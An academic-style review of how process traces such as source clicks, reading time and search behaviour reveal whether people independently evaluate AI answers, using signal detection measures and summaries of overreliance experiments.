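# Process traces of independent evaluation in AI-assisted reasoning: what clicks, reading time, think-alouds and edits reveal about judgement

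## What process traces are and what they would have to predict

A process trace is a record of what a person did while reaching a judgement. In research on AI-assisted reasoning, the judgement is usually whether to accept something an AI has produced, such as an answer, a piece of advice or an argument. The trace can include the sources she opened, the time she spent, the thoughts she spoke aloud, the edits she made to a draft, or her response to an interface that made her stop before accepting. Psychologists and interface designers collect these records to find out whether people judged the AI's output for themselves.

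Suppose a town official asks an AI whether the town should lower its speed limit. The AI says that a neighbouring town lowered its limit and collisions there fell by 15% over two years, that collisions across the whole region fell by about 15% over the same period, and that the lower limit therefore made the neighbouring town's roads safer. Both figures are correct, but the conclusion does not follow from them, since the neighbouring town did no better than the region as a whole. The official spends four minutes on the argument, opens the link to the collision statistics and finds that the numbers match. These traces suggest careful evaluation, but she wrongly accepts the argument.

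An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The official's argument had true premises but a bad inference, so the source she opened could confirm the premises but not the inference. Independent evaluation means judging an AI's output on its merits, so that one's verdict would change if the output were unsound. No single verdict, even a correct rejection, can establish this, because it depends on what the person would have done with a different argument. *Think Before You Accept (2026)* describes an experiment in which students accepted or rejected flawed AI suggestions for their writing, and some justified their decisions in writing. When the flaw was an invalid inference, students named the logical error in most of their justifications for rejecting the suggestion. When the suggestion ignored its context or didn't suit the genre, they often wrote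 only that the change was "unnecessary", a word that covered several kinds of reasoning. A student who finds a suggestion unnecessary might well have rejected a good one too.

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI output that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured these errors from behaviour. They distinguish both errors from trust, which is an attitude, since a person can distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it highly and never look at its output. They excluded studies that counted only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, because agreement is appropriate only when the AI is right.

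### The planted-error experiment

To count either kind of error, a researcher has to know which outputs are wrong. Experimenters usually prepare a set of items, arrange for the AI to be right on some and wrong on others, let participants accept or reject its output, and compare the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some working out. In their first study, 359 people solved seven puzzles. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, each time with a short rationale. People with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they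 followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, and they were more confident in their answers than those working alone.

Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that an experiment cannot show whether people rely on an assistant appropriately if the assistant is always correct. Experimenters should also vary the assistant's correctness independently of item difficulty. Otherwise, participants may do badly on the items it gets wrong just because those items are harder.

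Many experimenters ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's advice, then ask for a final answer. This shows who changed their mind and in which direction. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* warns that researchers can't infer reliance when the person's first answer already agrees with the AI's, which is usually the case. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions about subjects such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and news headlines, and found that people and AI disagreed at first in only about a third of cases.

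### Why verdicts alone are not enough

A person can get the right answer by blindly trusting an AI that happens to be right. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was correct in 77% of cases, so a person who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 77%, which is higher than many people score by thinking.

Wrong answers are ambiguous as well. Shaw and Nave use the phrase "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and they offer the gap in accuracy between correct and faulty advice as its behavioural signature. But the same gap would appear if people examined the faulty answer carefully and failed to find the fault. The two problems have different remedies, and acceptance rates do not show which one occurred.

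*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) divides people's response to an AI's answer into scepticism (seeing that the answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). All 18 studies in the paper's table looked at reliance, but only six looked at verification and two at scepticism. The paper suggests that behavioural traces may offer "a more direct window" on the steps between receiving an answer and relying on it.

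Outside the laboratory, including in legal work, there is often no answer key. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the AI rules of the New York courts, which in 2026 adopted a policy with an optional model rule for judges. Under that rule, a person who files a document prepared with AI must "carefully review" it and make sure that it cites no invented cases, and a signature certifies that the review took place. Williams argues that appropriate reliance depends on how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, and that nobody has good evidence on either rate for legal work. So the courts ask for process: training, checklists and duties of review. Williams adds that some errors can't be found by reviewing the draft. If the AI missed the controlling precedent, nothing in the text shows the omission, and the only way to find it is to do the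 research again.

The finished work is no better a guide. Mei and Weber (2025), in *Designing AI Systems that Augment Human Performed vs. Demonstrated Critical Thinking*, distinguish the thinking a person does without AI ("performed") from the thinking visible in a process or product that AI helped with ("demonstrated"). A well-argued essay written with a chatbot is evidence only of demonstrated thinking. They complain that several studies graded such essays and reported that AI improves critical thinking.

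### Fast and slow thinking

Most trace measures assume the two-process account of thinking, which Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous. In the version most relevant here, fast, intuitive thinking supplies a first answer, which the person may or may not then check by slow, analytical thinking. If people reason this way, slowness and effort should indicate checking, and an interface that slows people down should make them check. *Thinking Twice (2026)*, for instance, relies on this account in testing nudges towards reflection on people who solve brain-teasers with generative AI. But two of the account's theorists, Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define analytical thinking by its use of working memory and its capacity for hypothetical thinking, and treat speed only as a correlate. They list as fallacies the beliefs that intuition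 always causes the biases and analysis always gives the correct answers, and that fast thinking must be intuitive.

So a slow response isn't necessarily analytical, and an analytical one isn't necessarily correct. The official spent four minutes on the speed-limit argument and missed a flaw that a statistician might see in five seconds. Some critics also reject the two-process distinction altogether as vague or unsupported. Evans and Stanovich reply that these critics attack a generic version of the theory that few researchers need to defend. Even if the theory is wrong, a trace might predict good judgement for some other reason, but somebody would have to show that it does.

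### Telling discrimination from caution

Low overreliance doesn't by itself show good judgement, because a person who rejects everything has none. Researchers want to know whether people accept sound output more often than unsound output. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, can measure this separately from a person's general readiness to accept. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI, and Berger and colleagues built their model of advice-taking on that work.

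Let H be the share of sound output that a person accepts, and F the share of unsound output that the same person accepts. F is then the rate of overreliance, and 1 − H the rate of underreliance. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

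One can picture it like this. Every argument leaves the reader with some impression of its quality. Sound arguments leave a better impression on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The reader sets a cutoff and accepts whatever lies above it. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and it is zero for someone who accepts sound and unsound arguments equally often. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the reader tends to accept and a positive c that she tends to reject. (The formulas assume that impressions vary equally widely in both groups.)

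Suppose a reader accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25, her d′ is about 1.10 and her c about −0.29. A designer then adds a delay to the interface. The reader slows down and now accepts 60% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones. Her overreliance has halved, so a study that measured only overreliance would show an improvement. But z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84, so her d′ is still about 1.10, and only c has changed, to about +0.29. If half of the arguments are sound, she is right 70% of the time with or without the delay, because her underreliance has doubled from 20% to 40%, which offsets the drop in overreliance.

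| | Sound accepted (H) | Unsound accepted (F) | d′ | c | Accuracy if 50% are sound | Accuracy if 77% are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before slowing down | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 | 70% | 75% |
| After slowing down | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 | 70% | 65% |
| With better discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

The last column uses the share of correct AI decisions in Berger and colleagues' data. With an AI that good, the delay makes the reader's decisions worse. A cautious criterion helps only when the AI is often wrong, so experimenters who plant errors in half of their items make caution look less harmful than it would be with a better AI.

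In Shaw and Nave's study, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.6 and a c of roughly −1.1, which means they discriminated weakly and were very ready to accept. In the pooled data of Berger and colleagues, people who had first disagreed with the AI adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so they also discriminated weakly but tended to keep their own answers. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the second covers only disagreements, but advice to be more sceptical might have helped the first group and would probably have hurt the second.

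Other researchers also make this separation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* formally defines reliance as just the probability of following the AI. It distinguishes losses caused by following the AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell when to follow it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations (2026)*, people who could not check the AI's answers accepted more of them, both right and wrong, when they came with reasoning or an after-the-fact explanation. In signal detection terms, H and F rose together, which is mainly a shift in criterion.

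For arguments, some researchers use ratings instead of acceptances. *Label Over Logic (2026)* measures a "fallacy penalty", which is how much higher people rate the logical accuracy of comments without a fallacy than of comments with one. The penalty was 1.47 in the control condition and 1.28 when the comments were labelled as an AI's, but only 0.42 when they were labelled as a human's. So a discrimination score depends on the situation as well as the person, and changing the label can change it.

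Researchers can disagree for years about whether an intervention has changed discrimination or only the criterion. Games that train players to recognise misinformation techniques seemed to work, until an early reanalysis suggested that they only made people more likely to call any item false. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a later reanalysis of 33 studies with more than 37,000 participants, which found better discernment and no such bias. Reaching that result required the larger dataset and a method that separates discrimination from the criterion.

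### Five tests for a trace

A trace that showed independent evaluation, and not merely effort or caution, would have to pass five tests.

1. It predicts success on sound items as well as on unsound ones.
2. It does so within persons: the same reader does better on the items where she shows more of it.
3. It is selective, meaning that people show more of it when the output is wrong than when it is right.
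4. When an intervention raises it, discrimination rises too.
5. It still works when people know that someone is counting it.

The reader in the table shows why a study needs both sound and unsound items. Her reading time went up and her overreliance went down, so reading time would look like an excellent predictor if the study used only unsound items, but on sound items longer reading predicts failure. An improvement on unsound items with no loss on sound ones would already be worth having, but a study can't detect such a loss unless it includes sound items.

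Differences in ability and temperament confound comparisons between people. Shaw and Nave found that participants with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, consulted the chatbot less and were also more accurate when it was set to be faulty. If a researcher took not asking the chatbot as a trace of independent thought, it could predict success across people but might not show which puzzles a given person had thought about well. Comparing the same person's responses across items removes these differences, but the items vary in difficulty. People check more when they feel unsure, which is also when they are more often wrong, so checking can look harmful even when it helps. The cleanest remedy is to prepare a sound and a flawed version of each item and randomly assign which one each person sees.

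A test of selective checking also needs those paired versions, because flawed output may otherwise be longer or clumsier and take more time to read for that reason alone. A reader who spends four minutes on every argument is diligent, but her reading time doesn't show which arguments she doubted. If she spends longer on the flawed versions, she has reacted to something in them, even if she ends up accepting them.

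A correlation between a process trace and good judgement cannot establish that increasing the trace improves judgement. Able or motivated people may both check more and judge better, even if the checking doesn't help them. A reader may also open a source because she already suspects the argument is wrong, and then reject it. Her click predicts her success, but making other readers open the same source would not give them her suspicion. Trattner notes that even an association that persists after statistical adjustment shows neither that the behaviour caused the better judgement nor that the measure will predict anything for new people or new claims.

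Researchers therefore have to increase the behaviour in a randomly chosen group and then measure H and F. Even then, the experiment measures the effect of the whole interface. If one group sees the evidence and commits to a view before the AI's verdict appears, any improvement might come from the evidence, the extra effort or not being anchored by the verdict. Requiring people to pick a source also doesn't prove that they read it. Trattner also describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people who could or had to verify what a misleading AI assistant told them came to trust it less. Lower trust is the right response to a misleading assistant, but people who had come to distrust AI regardless of its accuracy would show it too.

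A trace might fail the intervention test and still be useful for measurement. A researcher could use clicks to detect when people stop evaluating, even if getting people to click more doesn't improve their judgement. A designer who wants to improve judgement by getting people to click more needs clicks to pass the test.

The last test matters most when the count has consequences. Participants in an experiment seldom know which of their clicks the researchers will score. A lawyer whose employer counted opened citations would know, and could open every one without reading it. Economists and statisticians call this problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The signature that certifies a careful review in the New York courts is an extreme case, because signing takes the same effort whether or not the review took place.

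### The dispute over measuring critical thinking

Some critics doubt that critical thinking is definite enough to measure. Sergeeva and Sergeeva observe in *THE GOAL* that it remains ill-defined after decades of debate. The philosopher Robert Ennis defines critical thinking as reasonable, reflective thinking about what to believe or do, and gives examples of its visible signs, such as offering clear reasons. But a person can meet this definition without showing any of the signs. There are at least 30 tests of critical thinking, built on different theories and covering different skills. Critical thinking courses hardly change people's scores, which may mean that the courses don't work or that the tests measure something else.

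Sergeeva and Sergeeva then examine the proxies that AI researchers use for critical thinking. One is whether people end up with true beliefs. They imagine a chatbot that lies, invents facts and uses every persuasive trick to convince people of a set of true claims. More people would then hold true beliefs, but nobody would say they had thought more critically. Another proxy is self-report, which often disagrees with performance. Older people, for example, report no more memory lapses than younger people but do worse on memory tests. They also cite work that found almost no correlation between being open to critical thinking and being able to do it. They call for a measure that does not rely only on the end result or only on self-report, and that captures changes along the way as well as at the end.

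A process trace is an obvious candidate for that, but the objection applies here too, because if nobody can define critical thinking, nobody can say that a click or a pause is an instance of it. The best reply is to drop the concept of critical thinking and use independent evaluation instead. Independent evaluation, as defined above, doesn't refer to reflection or any style of thought, and where the truth is known, d′ measures how well a person's verdicts track it. A trace that reliably predicts d′ is useful whatever it is a trace of, much as a doctor can use a blood marker before anyone understands the mechanism behind it. This reply also works for the lying chatbot, which I think of as the hard case, because people who believe whatever a persuasive chatbot tells them will also believe its false claims, and a planted error would reveal this.

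The reply works only where someone knows the correct answers. Experiments so far have mostly used puzzles, factual questions and short pieces of advice, with errors that the experimenters chose. The official with the speed-limit argument has no answer key, and the flaw in the argument was a bad inference between two true figures. A trace validated on false facts, which people can check by opening the right page, might predict very little about her judgement.

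## Opening sources: who checks AI answers and whether it helps

When the town official opened the link to the collision statistics, she made a verification click, a click that opens a source, reference or search page to check an AI's output. Researchers like clicks because a program can count them without interrupting anyone. For factual questions, clicks also look close to evaluation itself, since someone who never looks outside the AI's answer can judge it only by what she already knows and whether the answer is consistent.

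### How researchers record a click

The simplest method is link tracking, in which the page that shows the AI's answer also logs clicks on the answer's links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded for each question whether a participant had clicked at least one link. Link tracking misses activity elsewhere, such as a search in another tab or a question to a second chatbot. Kim and colleagues asked their participants not to search on their own, but nobody can enforce that outside an experiment. Link tracking also can't distinguish a reader who studies the linked page from one who closes it at once.

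In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) counted hovering over a citation as a check, which is a weaker action than opening the source. The citations were bare numerals, and the web address appeared when a participant moved the mouse over one. A cursor can cross a numeral by accident, though, and seeing an address doesn't involve reading the page.

A browser extension can record more than a link tracker. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had participants install one that logged the address of every tab they used during the task, then sorted the addresses into AI tools and ordinary websites. Participants checked a great deal, but only 1% of the ordinary websites they opened were links from the chatbot, even though its prepared answers came with working links. A link tracker would have missed almost all of this checking.

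The extension did not record what people did on a page or what information they found there, and participants could delete addresses from the log or do their checking in a separate browser window. Most people also abandoned the survey when they learned they would have to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

Researchers can also ask people whether they checked. At the end of the task, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and 33 of the 199 described checking every answer. According to the log, 82 people opened an ordinary website for every question, so a researcher with only the written answers would have missed more than half of them. The comparison is rough, because the question about trust was open-ended and did not ask how often participants had checked.

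### How often people check

Ding and colleagues' experiment comes closest to ordinary use, because people asked their own questions. In March 2024, 303 people each put ten questions to a website that used GPT-4 to give short answers with no citations, one citation or five. Participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (just under 10%). Hovering over a link counted as checking, so the share of answers whose sources they opened was no higher than this. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once.

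In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked a source for 26% of the answers that included sources. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people opened another page or tool for a little over 60% of the questions.

Differences in set-up explain much of this range. Ding and colleagues' participants only had to rate the answers, and nothing depended on whether the answers were true. Yazan and colleagues' participants had to choose an answer and could earn a small bonus for accuracy. They also had a web search button beside the chatbot and knew that an extension was logging their tabs. In a smaller think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, with a researcher on a video call, the click rate was 64%. These studies differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of being watched, but they suggest that click rates from an experiment may not be a good estimate of what people do at home. Someone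 with a worrying medical question might check more than Ding and colleagues' participants did, while people with casual questions probably leave most citations unopened.

### Citations raise trust without being opened

Citations can affect readers who don't open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-written answers to nine queries, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. A randomly chosen group saw answers with reference links, which were sometimes broken or invented. People who saw links trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them. Invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones. If many people had opened the links and cared about what they found, they should have trusted the answers with broken links less.

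Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust, and that one citation raised it as much as five. For some participants, they replaced the relevant citations with random ones from other people's questions. Answers with random citations earned less trust than those with relevant ones, but more than those with none. When people checked the random citations, however, the answers scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, against 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Checking may have exposed the irrelevant links, or the people who checked may have been more sceptical to start with.

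A link that adds no evidence but makes people more willing to believe an answer shifts their response criterion, in signal detection terms. Adding citations so that people can check answers may therefore increase overreliance among people who don't check.

A click on a source can come from suspicion or from interest, and a count of clicks does not distinguish the two. Ding and colleagues read a click as a sign of distrust. They take from the philosopher Annette Baier's work the idea that trust is "anti-monitoring", as when a customer who trusts her mechanic doesn't stand over him while he works. In their data, people gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Li and Aral report the opposite association, with people who trusted AI search more clicking more and spending less time evaluating the results. Yazan and colleagues found both patterns. People with high trust in chatbots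 were less likely to open other websites and more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot.

### Clicking when the sources are accurate

Kim and colleagues tested whether clicks were associated with better judgement. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two answer options each, and a response to each question from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Half of its responses included an explanation and half included three links, in every combination. The links came from an AI search engine and were all real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate.

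The questions were deliberately hard. One was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (about half do). In a pilot study, fewer than half of the participants had answered each chosen question correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible than the right one.

Each person saw four responses with links, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked on any. When people did click, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time if Theta was wrong and 81.7% of the time if it was right. When links were available and people left them alone, the figures were 24.2% and 74.8%. Because each question had only two answers, someone who got a question wrong when Theta was wrong must have accepted Theta's answer. The percentages therefore convert directly into H, F, d′ and c:

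| | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links offered and opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.57 | −0.62 |
| Links offered, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −0.03 | −0.68 |
| No links offered | 72.7% | 80.5% | −0.26 | −0.73 |

The d′ and c values are calculated from Kim and colleagues' pooled percentages, as if all the responses came from one person. With that caveat, they are encouraging, because people who opened a source accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Their criterion was nearly the same as that of people who didn't click, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not more cautious. But they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The d′ in the last row is negative because, without sources, people accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones, which reflects the choice of questions.

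Participants chose whether to click, however, and 45 people who clicked every time they could supplied 180 of the 318 responses for which somebody opened a link. The comparison is therefore largely between 45 diligent people and 189 who never clicked, and the diligent ones might have done better even without the links. Kim and colleagues compared responses with and without a click, but did not test whether the same person did better on the questions where they clicked.

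The researchers did randomise whether links appeared. Discrimination (d′) was about 0.13 with links, whether or not participants opened them, and −0.26 without links. Offering accurate sources therefore improved discrimination, but opening them may not explain all of the improvement. Some participants wrote that they treated a missing source as a red flag, and 29 said they had gone against Theta for that reason.

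### Clicks and time in the same experiment

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened a source about as often when the AI's answer was right (164 of 616 answers) as when it was wrong (154 of 616).

Time spent followed a different pattern. When Theta gave links, people spent longer on wrong answers than on right ones, both without an explanation (1.39 minutes versus 1.24) and with one (1.44 versus 1.30). When it gave no links, they did not spend longer on wrong answers, either without an explanation (0.89 minutes versus 1.05) or with one (1.05 versus 1.08).

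Kim and colleagues suggest that people who opened a source for a wrong answer sometimes found that it contradicted Theta, then took time to resolve the conflict. Dozens of participants said they went against Theta when the linked sources contradicted it. If that is right, people could not tell in advance which answers needed checking, but some of them noticed the problem once they looked. The click came too early to reflect doubt about the particular answer.

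People also spent longer on a question when they clicked a link (2.11 minutes) than when they had links but didn't click (1.08 minutes). They rated Theta's justification lower when they had clicked, especially if its answer was wrong. They may have clicked because the justification looked weak, or they may have thought less of it after reading the source.

### Checking as a habit

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. To check them, participants could question the chatbot further, press a search button, or use any other website or AI tool.

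Most people checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and the other 54 opened one for only some questions. The chatbot's correctness made no detectable difference to whether a person opened an ordinary website or consulted another AI tool, and the particular question made almost no difference. Checking depended overwhelmingly on the person, and people who trusted chatbots less opened websites more often.

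Neither experiment found selective checking, although one tracked supplied links and the other tracked open search. To check wrong answers more often than right ones, people need some sign of a problem before they check, and a fluent wrong answer may give none. Both teams chose wrong answers that would sound plausible, so people might check more selectively when an AI's errors are more obvious.

Checking every answer can help, since that includes the wrong ones. But the clicks of someone who does this show only that she has a habit of checking, and someone who never clicks may not have judged any particular answer to be sound.

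People were, however, more likely to open a website when they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot. This is not clear evidence of selective checking, because the same belief made people reject the chatbot's right answers as well as its wrong ones, and on balance it slightly lowered their accuracy. Yazan and colleagues also asked about difficulty only after each answer, so a person may have called a question hard because their search had turned up conflicting pages.

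### Why open search did not improve accuracy

The number of ordinary websites people opened did not predict whether they answered correctly. Yazan and colleagues separated differences between people from differences between one person's questions, which Kim and colleagues' analysis had mixed. People who opened more websites than others did no better overall, and people did no better on the questions for which they opened more websites.

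The result was different for other AI tools. People who consulted more of them than others did were more accurate, and an increase of one standard deviation was associated with about a third higher odds of a correct answer. But the same person was no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more tools. If a second AI's answer improved accuracy, the benefit should appear on those questions, so something else about these people, such as skill in using AI, is a likelier explanation. Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with other AI tools as an alternative to searching the web, but their within-person result gives that advice little support. The association was also clear only when the original chatbot was right, so it is poor evidence that a second AI helps people catch errors.

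Follow-up messages to the chatbot were a slightly better trace. People were more accurate on questions where they sent it more messages than they usually did. The effect was small and was one of several tested, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

In two further results, people's judgement differed but their rate of checking did not, so neither effect would have been visible in browser logs alone. People who were familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, but they were no more likely to check. When Yazan and colleagues gave the chatbot a warm style, with emojis and friendly phrases, people agreed more with its wrong answers, although they checked just as often.

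Kim and colleagues found an advantage for clicking and Yazan and colleagues did not, probably mainly because people found different material in the two studies. Kim and colleagues supplied three mostly accurate sources for each answer. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which the web itself is misleading. One asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer at the time was Suriname, but the chatbot answered French Guiana, which has more forest per person but is a French territory, not a country. For each question, the chatbot gave the most common misleading answer in the search results, so people who looked it up could easily find pages that agreed with it. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, and Yazan and colleagues think one agreeing page often satisfied them.

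The analysis of accuracy may also understate any benefit of checking, because it adjusted for how confident participants were and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. Participants reported both after answering. If checking improves judgement partly by changing those beliefs, adjusting for them removes part of its effect.

### When searching makes people believe false claims

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that checking can do harm by making misinformation more believable. They ran five experiments on popular news articles, and professional fact-checkers judged which articles were true and which were false or misleading. In two experiments, the researchers compared people they told to search online with people they did not. In the other three, each person rated an article,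 searched, and rated it again.

In all five, searching made people more likely to rate false articles as true. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of people who rated an article as true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
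| 3. Same people before and after, articles months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Same people before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5. Separate groups, with browser tracking | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the first experiment, the figure for false articles rose from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

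In the two experiments with separate groups, searching raised belief in true articles as well as false ones, so it seems mainly to have made people more willing to believe articles in general. When the same people rated an article twice, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones, so people probably became worse at telling them apart.

Aslett and colleagues favour an explanation based on "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little credible material to return. Low-quality sites copy stories from each other, while reliable outlets often ignore a false story or take weeks to correct it. A person who searches for the story may therefore find several pages that seem to confirm it.

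In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded the top ten Google results people saw and the pages they visited. Among people searching about false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about true articles. People whose results included a good share of unreliable sites believed the false articles more than the group that had not searched, but those who saw only very reliable sites did not.

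Search results also depended on how people worded their searches. In about 9% of searches, people pasted in the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste the headline. For a false article warning of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered".

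Aslett and colleagues did not randomise the quality of the search results, so people who got poor results may have differed from the others in other ways. The fact-checkers also agreed only moderately. When the analysis included only articles with a more secure verdict, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically clear in two of the four experiments reanalysed. By contrast, in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misinforming videos less credible after an internet search, with the average rating of the content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. That result covers only misinforming videos, so it doesn't show whether searching would also have lowered belief in accurate ones.

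These experiments concern news, not AI answers, and search engines have changed since Aslett and colleagues ran theirs between 2019 and 2021. But the same mechanism could easily apply to AI answers. A person who pastes a chatbot's claim into a search engine is searching with the chatbot's wording, just as some participants searched with the headline's. If the chatbot took its mistake from a misleading page, the search may lead to that same page.

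### Making people search

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how searching affects people's judgements of AI answers by randomly assigning who had to search. They showed 560 people nine answers from AI models, of which three were accurate, three contained a subtle error and three a gross one. One subtly wrong answer claimed that swallowed gum can often block the intestines. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw the top three Google results, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of it.

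People rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. Without search results, they gave accurate answers an average of 3.98 and subtly wrong ones 3.66, a gap of 0.32. Those who searched for themselves distinguished the two better, giving accurate answers an average of 4.16 and subtly wrong ones 3.42, a gap of 0.74. About nine in ten of the search results contained a correct answer, which probably explains why searching helped here but did harm in Aslett and colleagues' experiments.

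Search results do not always help people judge AI answers, even when they come from respectable sites. Huang and Hong, in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, asked 15 people to judge 30 ChatGPT answers about Alzheimer's disease, first without search results and then with ten of them. With the results, acceptance of the 28 right answers rose from 70% to 77%, but people also accepted more of the two wrong answers, an average of 1.47 instead of 1.00. The time per answer doubled. People who explored the links more deeply did better than those who skimmed them. With so few people and only two wrong answers, these findings are tentative, but they fit the possibility that glancing at search results increases people's trust in an answer more than it helps them judge it.

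In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the group shown ready-made results did almost as well as the group that searched. It rated subtly wrong answers 3.37 and accurate ones 3.99, a gap of 0.62, and marked down the errors just as well. Searching had a further benefit only for accurate answers, which people trusted more when they had found the confirmation themselves. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing good information, which people could do without clicking.

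## Opening the right evidence and still missing the error

A reader can open the right source, with the correct information visible, and still accept a wrong answer. Blanchard and colleagues therefore separate attempted verification from successful verification, and a click records only the attempt. To find out how often attempts fail, a researcher has to know which evidence would expose the error and whether the person opened all of it. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology made it possible to know both in simulated control-room experiments published between 2008 and 2012.

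### The simulated control room

The participants were engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions in range automatically. Occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor failed, and an automated aid raised an alarm and named the fault. The students had to decide whether to act on that diagnosis.

Operators could use tank levels, gas flows and history graphs to confirm or refute a diagnosis, but each stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds. The experimenters had listed in advance the readings needed to check each diagnosis fully, so they could compare the clicks logged with that list. A browser log is much less exact, because one web page may hold dozens of facts. Operators also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at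 random, so they had to check diagnoses while doing other work.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed 23 operators who all knew that their diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. When it eventually gave a false diagnosis, 74% followed it. Of those, 80% had skipped at least some of the evidence, but the other 20% had opened every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong.

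In this experiment, clicks still predicted fairly well who would catch the aid's false diagnosis. On the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, people who later caught the false diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings on average, and those who later missed it opened 49%. But only about six people caught it, and because the comparison is between people, the thorough ones may simply have been better operators.

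The next experiment gave less support to clicks as evidence of judgement. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 42 students one of three versions of the aid, while 14 others diagnosed every fault by hand. The aid was right about 18 faults and then wrong about one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the false diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 people working by hand identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard.

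Eleven of the 18 people who followed the false diagnosis had opened everything they needed to refute it. Even if all 24 people who rejected it had also opened everything they needed, 11 of the 35 who did so (31%) would still have got it wrong. The two groups did not differ clearly in the share of necessary readings they opened.

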